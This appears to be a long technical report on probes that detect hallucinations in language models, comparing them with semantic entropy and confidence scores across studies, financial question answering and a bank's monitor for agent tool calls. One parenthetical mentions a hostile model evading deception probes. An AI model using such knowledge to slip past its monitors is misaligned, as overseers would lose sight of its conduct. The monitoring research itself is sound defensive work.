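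A person who checked 50 of the labels by web search agreed with 84% of them. In a more demanding test, the researchers inserted 904 errors into reworded Wikipedia passages. Claude caught 729 of them (80.6%) and wrongly marked 15.8% of the unchanged entities as errors. Every error it missed was one it had not listed as an entity.

The same process labelled the test answers, so this noise affects the test results as well as the training. If Claude marks a genuine entity as invented and the probe correctly does not flag it, the test counts a miss. The test also omits any errors that Claude did not list.

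### How the probe learns from the labels

Every token inside an entity gets that entity's label, and all other tokens count as not hallucinated. The simpler of the two probes is linear and uses activations from a layer 95% of the way through the network.

Labelling every token alike is crude. If a model invents the phrase "born in 2002", only the last token, "02", may be wrong. Obeso and colleagues therefore trained the probe to minimise a sum of two penalties:

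loss = (1 − ω) × Σ aᵢ × BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω × Σ BCE(yₛ, highest p in s)

The first sum runs over tokens i and the second over entities s. The label y is 1 for hallucinated and 0 otherwise, and p is the probe's score. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is −ln p when the label is 1 and −ln(1 − p) when it is 0, so it grows as the score moves away from the label.

Suppose an invented date has three tokens, which the probe scores at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Without the weight aᵢ, the first sum adds a penalty of 2.30 + 1.61 + 0.11, or about 4.0, because two of the tokens scored low. The second adds only 0.11, because one high score is enough. If the date had been correct, the second penalty would have been 2.30, so the probe has to give every token of a genuine entity a low score.

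During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the first sum gives the probe plenty of training signal early on and the second later focuses it on the token containing the error. The weight aᵢ is 10 inside an entity and 1 elsewhere because ordinary tokens would otherwise dominate the first sum.

The second version of the probe uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds small trainable matrices to the layers below the probe. Training adjusts these together with the probe to make the network's activations easier to classify. Because the same layers produce the answer, this training can also change the answers. On Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA raised the AUROC on LongFact from 0.854 to 0.894, but GPT-4.1, as judge, preferred the altered model's answers to the original's only 34% of the time. Most of the published LoRA results come from this setting.

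Obeso and colleagues fixed nearly all of the damage with a stronger constraint, which penalised the model for departing from its original token probabilities. The judge then preferred the model's answers 52.8% of the time, and the AUROC fell only to 0.890. They recommend this version, but an operator who doesn't want to alter the model at all can use the linear probe.

### Semantic entropy

The main baseline for the probes was semantic entropy, which needs neither labelled examples nor access to activations. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* to catch confabulations, their term for wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so that the model may answer differently if asked again. For example, when they asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct protein variant,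 KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D.

The method has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with randomness switched on. Farquhar and colleagues used ten samples.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model judges. "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore count as one answer.
3. Compute the entropy over the groups, where p(c) is the share of samples in group c:

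SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

(Where token probabilities are available, p(c) can use these instead of simple counts. Farquhar and colleagues found that both versions perform similarly.)

Suppose ten answers to a question about someone's birthplace split into groups of 7, 2 and 1. The entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23, or about 0.80 nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Ten different birthplaces would give the maximum, ln 10, or about 2.30.

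If all ten answers name the same wrong town, they form one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is zero because ln 1 = 0. Ten correct answers also give zero, so no threshold can separate the two cases. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not help with systematic errors.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected errors that a model repeated in all 15 samples. On science questions put to Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for errors that varied and 0.46 for errors that did not. That drop was almost inevitable, because semantic entropy relies on variation between samples. The probe result is more informative. The AUROC of a probe trained on the same kind of question fell from 0.92 to 0.79, so activations contain some evidence of consistent errors, but less than of errors that vary.

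Larger models made fewer errors that varied between samples than small models did, but about as many consistent errors, or slightly more. If this trend holds, sampling will catch a shrinking share of errors. Tan and colleagues recovered some of the loss by having a second model read the answer and adding a probe on its activations, which raised the score from 0.79 to 0.87. Different models seldom share consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong.

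Sampling also takes far more computation than a probe, especially on long answers. Obeso and colleagues applied semantic entropy to long answers by sampling ten continuations from just before each entity and comparing them in pairs. A follow-up paper, *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), counted about 64 checkable entities in the average answer to such prompts. For that many entities, the method needs 640 extra continuations and up to 5,760 judgements of whether one implies another, while a linear probe needs only one weighted sum per token.

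Results from another team's factuality probes, published in the Findings of EMNLP 2025, a language processing conference, support this at a larger scale. The tests covered models with up to 405 billion parameters, and the probes used up to 100 times less computation than sampling-based methods.

### How well the probes work

The following results are for Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model that Obeso and colleagues tested. The recall figures use a threshold at which each method wrongly flags 10% of the genuine entities.

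| Test set | AUROC: semantic entropy | AUROC: linear probe | AUROC: LoRA probe | Recall: semantic entropy | Recall: linear probe | Recall: LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 39% | 65% | 72% |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 26% | 65% | 71% |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 55% | 86% | 95% |
| MATH (worked solutions) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 40% | 69% | 65% |

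The probes did as well on HealthBench as on LongFact, even though the training data included no HealthBench prompts. Simpler measures of the model's uncertainty about its next token reached an AUROC of at most 0.76 on either set of long answers. Asking the model whether one of its own sentences contained a hallucination worked moderately well for trivia (AUROC 0.81 to 0.89) but poorly for long answers (0.58 to 0.68).

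The comparison on long answers is probably a little unfair to semantic entropy. Farquhar and colleagues warned that when a model rewrites a sentence from a biography, it may describe the person's family one time and profession the next, which looks like uncertainty about the facts. They avoided this by turning each claim into questions and sampling answers to those. Obeso and colleagues sampled continuations directly, which risks this problem. Short trivia answers don't have it, and on those the linear probe scored 0.92 with Llama-3.1-8B, almost the same as semantic entropy at 0.91. The simple entropy of the next token did better than either, at 0.94. On the 70B model, though, the linear probe was well ahead even on trivia.

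Older results were also less favourable to probes. Farquhar and colleagues compared semantic entropy with a simple classifier trained on the model's final activations. Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy scored 0.790 and the classifier 0.687. The classifier did even worse when the test questions came from a different dataset. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues found in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* that their probes transferred poorly from one task to another.

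Much of the difference probably comes from the training data. Farquhar and colleagues used 400 training examples per dataset, while Obeso and colleagues used about 25,000 answers for each of their two main models, most of them long and full of entities. The type of text also mattered, since probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones. Probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 lower on short answers than probes trained on short ones.

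The result on mathematics is the most surprising, because the training data contained no mathematics and the solutions contain hardly any entities. Obeso and colleagues used the highest token score in each solution to predict whether the final answer was wrong, and the linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.86. The probe therefore detects more than invented names and dates, although it may be responding to the model's uncertainty rather than to falsehood.

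Probes also transferred between models. When a probe attached to one model scored text written by another, its AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its score on its own model's text. An operator who rents a model and can't see its activations can therefore pass each answer through an open model and read the activations there, though this requires an extra pass. *Grounding Probes* (2026) applies this idea to answers that should stay within supplied documents. Its probe reached an AUROC of 0.89 with all the test data pooled and 0.86 when averaged by task.

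Rare errors remain a problem for both kinds of probe. *Grounding Probes* reports an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.76 overall but only 0.40 for two models that hallucinated in roughly 10% of cases. At a 10% false-positive rate, an entity probe would wrongly flag about six entities in an answer with 64 genuine ones and no errors. If six of the 64 were invented, the LoRA probe would catch about four of them and wrongly flag nearly six others. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for production, and that seems right where every flag goes to a paid reviewer.

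### Acting on a flag

An operator could also let the probe stop the answer. Obeso and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that their models mostly got wrong. If any token scored above a threshold, the system stopped generating and replied that it did not know. With the threshold at 0.5, their percentages for Llama-3.3-70B work out as follows for every 1,000 questions:

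| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the probe | 212 | 549 | 239 |
| With the probe | 96 | 95 | 809 |

The probe removed 83% of the wrong answers and 55% of the right ones. Accuracy on the questions the system still answered rose from 27.9% to 50.4%, so about half of those answers were still wrong. Qwen-2.5-7B, a weaker model, gained less, going from 5.5% to 11.3%, because it got few answers right to begin with.

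Prasad and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire tried a less drastic response. When their probe flagged an entity, the model had to keep, retract or correct it. They also trained the model, Gemma-3-12B, to choose better among these options, using other probes to score its attempts. The flags had a precision of 85% and a recall of 56%, so the probe missed 44 of every 100 hallucinations. Of the 56 it caught, the model corrected about 12, retracted 20 and mishandled 24.

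Overall, hallucinations fell by 58% compared with the original model. The largest share, 35 percentage points, came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, after which the model made fewer errors in the rest of the text. With the same flags but no extra training, the original model hallucinated roughly 30% less, so an operator could get about half of the benefit by training only the probes.

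An operator should expect worse performance than these figures suggest. Prasad and colleagues used LongFact and LongFact++ prompts, which draw out invented details, and precision would be lower on traffic with fewer errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded the results with the same prompts and search tools that had produced the training labels, so the grading could repeat mistakes in those labels, although the researchers checked samples by hand.

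### Detector or explanation

The operator's screen highlights flagged text within moments of its appearing, in a stronger colour for a higher probe score. A reviewer can then look up a handful of details instead of some sixty. But a highlighted citation may refer to a paper that does not exist, give the wrong year for a real paper, or be a correct reference of the kind that Claude could not confirm in its searches. The score doesn't distinguish between these cases or supply the right reference.

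A probe that flags an invented date does not explain why the model invented it. A successful probe shows that a property can be decoded from the activations, but as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, this does not show that the model depends on that information in its decisions. For example, a probe on a second model that only reads the finished text can flag an invented date almost as well as a probe on the model that wrote it, even though the second model's activations played no part in producing the date.

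The LoRA version is even less of an explanation, because training changes the activations to make them easier to classify. The probe's input is then partly a product of its own training and no longer shows what the original model represented.

One way to test whether a probe detects the cause of an error is to change the model's activations along the probe's direction and see whether the answer changes. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) cites research from the same year in which probes could flag a hallucination but could not be used to steer the model to correct it. If that holds generally, these probes detect something that accompanies the error, so they can flag it but not diagnose its cause.

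In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to find features that indicate whether a model recognises an entity as one it can recall facts about. These features affect whether the model attempts an answer, which partly explains why it invents details about some names but declines to answer questions about others. An operator who could trace a run of false citations to this mechanism might send questions about unfamiliar names to a search tool before the model answers.

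## What hallucination probes measure: knowledge recall or truth

A probe that flags invented names may only be detecting that the model does not recognise the name. An invented citation is both false and unfamiliar to the model, so a test on invented citations can't show whether the probe detects falsehood or unfamiliarity. The difference matters when a model readily recalls something false, because a probe that detects only unfamiliarity would miss the error. An operator can conclude less from an unflagged answer if the probe misses such errors.

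### Errors that the model recalls

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of error. An unassociated hallucination is a wrong answer that draws little on what the model learned about the subject. Given "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of", a model that has learned nothing about her may write "Portland". An associated hallucination comes from a strong but misleading association with the subject. Given "Barack Obama was born in the city of", a model may write "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu" because Obama and Chicago so often appear together in its training text. The paper itself contains a similar error, giving "Barack Obama studied in the city of Chicago" as a true sentence, although he taught there and studied elsewhere.

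In the experiment, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B completed 12,293 sentences about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. Both are small base models with no training as assistants. Llama completed 3,506 of the sentences correctly.

To sort the wrong answers, Cheang and colleagues stopped the model from using the person's name. They blocked the attention through which later tokens draw on the name's activations, then measured how far the probabilities of the next token moved. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

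JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M), with M = (P + Q)/2

P holds the probabilities before the block and Q those after it, and the sums run over all possible tokens. The divergence is 0 if the block changes nothing and at most ln 2, or about 0.69. If the block cuts the probability of "Chicago" from 80% to 10%, the divergence is 0.28, counting all other tokens as one. If it cuts "Portland" from 10% to 8%, the divergence is below 0.001.

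The threshold was the average divergence for correct answers. Of Llama's wrong answers, 1,406 were above it and counted as associated, and 7,381 were below it and counted as unassociated. This is a strict test because some correct answers also fall below the threshold, so the unassociated group probably includes errors that relied on the name to some extent.

This sorting rule guaranteed that blocking attention would affect associated errors much as it affected correct answers. The researchers therefore also corrupted the activations at the name and at the last token of the prompt, which they had not used for sorting. Each corruption strongly affected correct answers and associated errors, but affected unassociated errors much less. The model seems to produce "Chicago" by the same process whether the answer is right or wrong.

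Detection scores for Llama differed accordingly:

| Detector | AUROC, unassociated errors | AUROC, associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Wikipedia page views of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |

I find the last row the most informative.

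Page views contain no information about the answer, yet they separated correct answers from unassociated errors almost as well as the probes. A detector can therefore score close to 0.9 on these errors by measuring how famous the person is.

The best probe scored 0.69 on associated errors, which is above chance, so the activations carry some information about truth or something correlated with it, but too little to be usable. At a threshold of 0.5, detection caught 60% of associated errors and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers, compared with 87% and 7.5% for unassociated errors.

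Associated errors are also more common on topics people are likely to ask about. They made up 14% of Llama's answers about the most-viewed people and 1% of its answers about the least-viewed. But these were short completions by small models, and these proportions may differ in long answers from a modern assistant.

### Benchmarks that give the answer away

Some high detection scores come from the way researchers built the test. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tests 22 detection methods on six datasets, mainly with Llama-3.3-70B. In four of them, the text that the model reads already contains answers from the dataset. One of these is *HaluEval* (2023), whose 30,000 hallucinated samples came from an automatic process designed to write errors. Such errors can differ in wording from correct answers, and a probe may learn to detect those differences.

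As a control, Hussain and Kantarcioglu scored answers by word overlap alone, giving rare words more weight. This reached an AUROC of 0.98 on *HaluEval* without using activations. The control isn't fully reliable, because the printed formula compares the wrong answer with the reference answer, which would give both answers in a pair the same score. The program presumably compares each answer with the reference instead.

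A rerun of DRIFT, Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own probe, gives more direct evidence. DRIFT records how activations change between four layers in the upper part of the network. It scored 0.96 on *HaluEval* with the supplied answers and 0.62 when the model wrote its own.

The other three datasets in the table below are TruthfulQA, HaluBench and RAGTruth. TruthfulQA's questions invite common misconceptions, HaluBench mixes several subjects, and RAGTruth's answers should stay within retrieved documents. SAPLMA is a simple probe from 2023 that reads the activations of one layer at the last token. MIND and HaloScope also read activations but are trained without human labels, and SelfCheckGPT compares ten sampled answers.

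| Method | TruthfulQA | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| DRIFT | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| MIND | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| HaloScope | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Word-overlap control | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |

SAPLMA and DRIFT stayed well above chance on the first two datasets, and on HaluBench both averaged 0.88 across twelve models. MIND and HaloScope fell to about chance on TruthfulQA and RAGTruth. Even the higher scores should be discounted, because the control scored 0.77 on HaluBench, although Hussain and Kantarcioglu's summary puts it at about 0.50. The probes lead the control by about 0.14 on HaluBench and by only 0.04 to 0.06 on TruthfulQA. Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat a lead below 0.05 as a possible artefact.

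Hussain and Kantarcioglu call RAGTruth unsolved for methods that read activations. That now looks wrong, since *Grounding Probes* reached 0.88 to 0.89 on RAGTruth's test answers with a linear probe. The amount of training data probably explains much of the gap. Hussain and Kantarcioglu had about 400 training answers, and DRIFT computes 49,164 numbers for each one, so it could easily memorise them. *Grounding Probes* used 15,090 answers and still had to restrict the probe to prevent memorisation. Its model also reads the documents alongside the answer, so the probe can detect a mismatch between the two texts without having to judge a fact from memory.

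### One direction, and where it fails

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, asked how complicated a probe needs to be. They used datasets that pair true and false answers, had three models of about 7 billion parameters read them, and averaged the activations for each group:

δ = μ₁ − μ₀, score = δ · h

μ₁ is the average for false answers, μ₀ the average for true ones, and h the activations for a new answer. The score measures how far h lies in the direction from true to false. This single direction gave an average AUROC of 0.834, while a linear probe free to use every dimension reached 0.952.

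The extra accuracy can come from cancelling noise. Suppose one activation rises when an answer is false but also when the topic is medical, and a second rises only when the topic is medical. Subtracting the second from the first indicates more accurately whether an answer is false, even if the second has the same average for true and false answers.

When Lee and colleagues removed δ from the activations, detection fell to 0.499. The mathematics nearly guarantees this result, because once both groups have the same average, logistic regression (the usual way to train a linear probe) does best on its training data by giving every activation a weight of zero. Better evidence that the signal is simple is that a small neural network, which could have learned more complicated patterns, always had an AUROC within 0.002 of the linear probe's.

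The direction is simple but not universal. Lee and colleagues compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Directions from two halves of TruthfulQA with different question categories had a similarity of about 0.85, but directions from different datasets had a similarity of about 0.12. If there were one direction for truth in general, the second figure should be much higher.

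A small pilot also tested answers that a model had generated itself. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TruthfulQA, a probe scored 0.943 on the paired answers, but the direction learned from those pairs scored 0.477 on the model's own 817 answers, no better than guessing. The direction learned from the pairs had a cosine similarity of −0.095 with the direction for generated answers.

One possible explanation is that the paired test uses falsehoods written by someone else, whereas the model's own errors are all answers it found likely. But the probe wasn't simply detecting unlikely text, because perplexity, a standard measure of how unlikely text is, scored only 0.53 on average across the paired datasets. The pilot covers one model and one dataset, and Lee and colleagues do not report how well a probe trained on the generated answers would have done. The result does not count directly against the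 entity probes of Obeso and colleagues, which were trained on long model-written answers. It does give operators a reason to ask anyone selling a detector whether the errors in its training data were made by a model answering questions or written by someone for a dataset.

### Steering does not repair the answers

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tested whether steering, which moves a model's activations along a probe's direction, can correct the model's errors. Seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters each answered 500 trivia questions. For each question a model got wrong, the researchers added a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations just before the first answer token and had the model answer again. They tried six multiples on each model, three positive and three negative, and none of the 42 combinations of model and multiple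 corrected any answer.

This result is limited evidence about causes, because adding a direction can't supply a fact that the model never learned, and the smallest models got under 15% of the questions right to begin with. Roy and colleagues also changed only one layer and one position at a time. Lee and colleagues did find an effect when a model chose among supplied answers. Steering Qwen2.5-7B moved its TruthfulQA multiple-choice score by 0.058 between the two extremes of steering, while random directions had no systematic effect. But choosing a correct answer from a list is much easier than producing one. An operator therefore needs to respond to a flag with something other than steering, such as a search or a refusal.

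### Why two studies disagree about output confidence

Roy and colleagues also compared probes with output confidence, measured as the length-adjusted probability the model assigned to its own answer. Confidence had a higher AUROC than the probes in all five models with 410 million parameters or more, ranging from 0.71 to 0.76 against 0.66 to 0.73. For Qwen2.5-7B, confidence scored 0.752 and the probe 0.671. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found almost the reverse, with answer probability performing near chance and the best probes far above it.

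The two studies tested different things under the same name:

| Test | Source of the answers | Labels | AUROC of output confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roy and colleagues, TriviaQA | The tested model, in a few words | Exact match with a reference | 0.71–0.76 |
| Hussain and Kantarcioglu, TruthfulQA | The dataset | Pairs of right and wrong answers | 0.51 |
| Hussain and Kantarcioglu, RAGTruth | Apparently six older models | Human annotation | 0.52 |
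| Hussain and Kantarcioglu, HaluBench | Described as freely generated | An LLM judge | 0.56 |

The choice of questions matters most. Trivia questions are often obscure, and a model that hasn't learned the answer spreads its probability over many names. TruthfulQA is full of popular myths, to which a model may assign high probability. For example, one of Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own methods measures how much the activations vary between repeated answers, on the assumption that more variation means more error. It scored 0.27 on TruthfulQA because the activations varied less for false answers than for true ones.

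Trivia also favours confidence scores because its answers are short. Nearly every token in a three-word answer belongs to the name in question, whereas averaging over a hundred routine words in a paragraph can hide one doubtful date. When a dataset supplies the answers, the score measures the probability the model assigns to someone else's text, which differs from its confidence in its own answers.

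The labels may also make confidence look better at predicting errors than it is. Exact matching marks a correct answer as wrong if the model adds a phrase or uses another form of the name. If models are also less certain when they write answers in an unusual form, some of the measured accuracy comes from predicting the answer's format.

Cheang and colleagues found both results in one experiment, with the same model, format and labelling method. The probability of Llama's answer scored 0.86 on unassociated errors and 0.49 on associated ones. So an operator can't use published averages to choose between confidence and a probe. The choice depends on which errors its users encounter and how long the answers are. On long answers, Obeso and colleagues' entity probes clearly outperformed token uncertainty.

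### The case for a signal of weak recall

Probes may still be useful even if their signal reflects recall. In the experiment by Cheang and colleagues, 84% of Llama's errors were unassociated. Invented citations and court cases are usually errors of this kind, so a probe that detects weak recall catches much of what operators worry about. Targeting weak recall alone may even work better, since detection scores dropped from about 0.9 to about 0.8 when Cheang and colleagues mixed both kinds of error in training and testing.

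Another advantage of a probe is that it can read the activations before the model writes anything, whereas output confidence needs at least some output. Roy and colleagues suggest using this early signal to decide whether to fetch documents before the model answers. Their scores at that point were weak, 0.63 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.66 for the best model, but a weak signal may be enough because an unnecessary search does far less harm than an unnecessary refusal.

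Activations also reflect more than recall. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes probes that detect whether a conclusion follows from its premises. On logical structures absent from the training data, they scored 0.95 to 0.96, compared with 0.76 for a baseline that used only the words. Much of the signal remained without the premises, so part of it reflects how plausible the conclusion sounds on its own, but part of it did depend on the premises. In *Grounding Probes*, which tests whether documents support an answer, probes scored at least 0.166 higher than the same models did when asked directly. Probes seem to come closest to measuring correctness when the model is given the evidence.

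The defence is weakest for short factual answers, where token probabilities detect weak recall about as well as a probe does and require no extra training.

### What a silent probe tells an operator

When a recall probe stays silent, the answer is less likely to be a guess. Whether it is also less likely to be a confident mistake is another matter, and a further experiment by Cheang and colleagues gives an idea of the size of the problem. They trained Llama to refuse questions on which it made unassociated errors, while keeping its correct answers. On new questions it refused 82% of those that had produced unassociated errors, 28% of those that had produced associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. Applied to 1,000 answers about the most popular people in their sample, these rates would give:

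| | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 520 | 367 |
| Associated errors | 140 | 101 |
| Unassociated errors | 340 | 61 |
| Share wrong | 48% | 31% |

The filter is a refusal rule, not a probe, and the rates may differ for popular people, but any detector with similar rates would have the same effect. The remaining answers are more accurate overall, but all the improvement came from removing guesses. Associated errors went from 27 to 28 for every 100 correct answers, and their share of all errors rose from 29% to 62%.

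An operator should therefore not display "verified" next to an unflagged answer. Suppose a company changes its chief executive after a model's training ends. The model may recall the former one easily, and a probe for weak recall would have no reason to fire. Only a source outside the model can reveal the error. (Probes for deception have a similar gap: in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026), a hostile model escaped detection because its rationalisations lacked the internal conflict that the probes look for.)

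A probe's failure to flag a claim may be even weaker evidence that the claim is true later in a long answer. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) examined runs of consecutive false claims in answers by four Qwen models. Semantic entropy, which measures disagreement between sampled answers, was 28% to 34% lower on the later claims in a run than on the first, although the later claims made up 79% of the total. Once a model has invented an employer for somebody, it can add a matching job title and start date with little uncertainty. The paper did not test probes, so an operator would have to check whether they weaken in the same way.

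Operators can find out what a probe misses by checking a random sample of *unflagged* answers against outside sources. Answers about popular subjects and facts that change over time should make up a larger share of the sample, since recalled errors are most likely there. Reviewing only the flagged answers measures the probe's precision but not how many errors it missed. It can also mislead over time, because if a new model guesses less but recalls as many falsehoods as before, the number of flags will fall while confident errors continue at the same rate.

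## Financial question answering and the rules banks work under

Questions about company accounts are a convenient test for confident errors because the model receives a document containing the facts, and a program can check its answer against a known number. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) tested three small open models (Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B) on such questions and compared a probe with the models' own uncertainty signals.

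Most of the questions come from FinQA, a set that financial analysts wrote about the filings of S&P 500 companies. A typical question asks for a percentage change, so the model has to find two figures in a crowded table and do a calculation. Wang used about 6,100 FinQA questions and 1,138 shorter ones from a second set, TAT-QA. The grading program accepted answers within 2% of the reference and allowed differences of scale, such as 5 instead of 0.05, but rejected answers with the wrong sign.

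### Errors that survive eight repeats

To measure confidence, Wang had each model answer every question in a large sample eight more times with randomness switched on. An answer counted as confident if all eight repeats agreed with it. On FinQA, 82% of Qwen's answers were confident, and 23% of those were wrong. For Llama, 36% were confident, and 15% of those were wrong.

Repeating every question eight times costs too much for most services, so Wang compared the probe with cheaper signals. Three of them use the probabilities that the model gave its tokens. The fourth, P(True), comes from showing the model its own answer and asking whether it is correct:

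P(True) = p(true) / [p(true) + p(false)]

If the model gives "true" a probability of 0.6 and "false" 0.2, the score is 0.75. The probe is linear and reads activations two thirds of the way through the network, averaged over the tokens of the answer. Wang trained it on answers already marked right or wrong and tested it on questions about other filings. The AUROC scores on FinQA were:

| Model | All answers: best cheap signal | All answers: probe | Confident answers: best cheap signal | Confident answers: probe |
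|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.76 |

The low-compute signals lose most of their value among confident answers, as expected, since these are the answers the model keeps giving. The probe loses much less. A classifier that combined all four signals came within 0.02 of the probe across all of Llama's answers, but it was at least 0.10 behind on every model's confident answers.

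The right baseline for these scores is an untrained model, not chance. Wang also trained a probe on a copy of Qwen with random weights, and the probe still reached 0.63 by picking up surface features of the text. The 0.70 for Llama's confident answers is a modest gain over that figure.

Much of the signal is also present before the model starts its answer. A probe that used only the end of the prompt scored 0.70 to 0.73 on confident FinQA answers. Including the answer raised the score by about 0.04 for Qwen and Gemma and by almost nothing for Llama. The probe therefore seems to respond largely to which questions a model tends to get wrong, and only partly to the mistake itself.

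The results on TAT-QA were weaker. Overall, the probe did no better than the easily computed signals combined. It did lead on confident answers, but these contained so few errors (44 to 74 per model) that the lead could be due to chance for two of the three models. When the probe was trained on one set of questions and tested on the other, its score fell by 0.07 to 0.16 and it usually did worse than the easily computed signals. This happened even though both sets consist of numerical questions about company filings, so a bank should expect to need new labelled answers for every new task.

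### Which mistakes the probe finds

Wang sorted the wrong FinQA answers by program. In a computation error, the model's written reasoning contains all the right figures but arrives at a wrong value. In a selection error, at least one of the figures is missing, perhaps because the model read the wrong year. A sign error reports a fall as a rise or the reverse. These are the results for Qwen's confident errors:

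| Type of error | Share of confident errors | AUROC: probe | AUROC: cheap signals combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | 38% | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Selection | 38% | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Sign | 11% | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Scale (wrong by a power of ten) | 4% | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Abstention ("the filing does not provide this figure") | 9% | 0.98 | 0.96 |

The probe's lead is largest for computation and sign errors, and the other two models show the same pattern. But computation errors are also the easiest to catch by checking the text, because the written reasoning contains all the right figures. A second model, or a program that redoes the sum, could often find and correct the mistake. Wang did not test any detector that reads the reasoning, so a bank can't yet know whether the probe catches errors that a recalculation would miss.

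### Reviewing 200 answers out of 1,000

Take 1,000 of Qwen's FinQA answers, of which 301 are wrong, and a team with time to check 200. Wang's percentages work out as follows:

| Order of review | Errors found | Confident errors found (of about 190) | Errors left in the other 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 60 | 38 | 241 |
| Lowest P(True) first | 111 | 44 | 190 |
| Cheap signals combined | 114 | 48 | 187 |
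| Most suspicious probe score first | 135 | 76 | 166 |

Checking answers in order of probe score finds more than twice as many errors as checking at random. It also finds 24 more (95% interval about 10 to 35) than ordering by P(True), the model's own estimate that its answer is correct. P(True) is hardly better than random checks at finding confident errors.

The same figures can help a bank decide how many reviewers to pay for. The first hundred answers in the probe's order contain about 81 errors, the second hundred about 54 and the third about 39. A random hundred would contain about 30, so even the third hundred is worth checking before the remaining answers.

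Of the 800 answers that nobody checks, 21% are still wrong. Wang proposes the probe only for deciding which answers people should check first, and says that such a monitor does not certify answers.

The gain depends on the model. For Llama, whose uncertainty is easier to see, the probe and the combined low-compute signals each found 38% of the errors. The example also assumes reviewers recognise every error they look at, and uses an error rate far higher than a bank would want in a product. Wang tested no model above 9 billion parameters and switched off Qwen's reasoning mode, so the mix of errors in a leading model of late 2026 may be quite different.

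### What a bank can do through an API

Many banks rent models through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send a prompt and receive text but not read the activations that a probe needs. Wang did not test the workaround of reading a second model's activations instead.

Wang lists P(True) and token probabilities as the only options for API customers, but both require an API that returns probabilities. A bank that gets only text can still ask the same question several times and compare the answers. On Llama, this worked better than the probe, with an AUROC of 0.82 on all FinQA answers. It scored 0.65 on Qwen, which repeats more of its errors.

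The provider could compute the score and send it with the answer. The bank would then need to know the score's error rates on its own questions, because the probe transferred badly between two sets of questions about company filings.

### Barclays' monitor for agents

In October 2026 the trade publication Risk.net reported on a system at Barclays that reads the internal states of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. Mannix (2026) calls the system a "research setup" in *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue*. It appears to use the method that Tatsat and Shater (2026), two quantitative analysts at the bank, described in May in *Beyond the Black Box*.

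Their monitor reads the model just before each step, when the agent either answers directly or calls a tool, for example to look up a share price or send an instruction to a client. It works as follows:

1. Average the activations over the last 32 tokens before the step, at several layers.
2. Convert them into features with sparse autoencoders that other teams had already trained.
3. Feed selected features to two linear probes. One estimates whether the step needs a tool, and the other rates the next tool call as low, medium or high risk.

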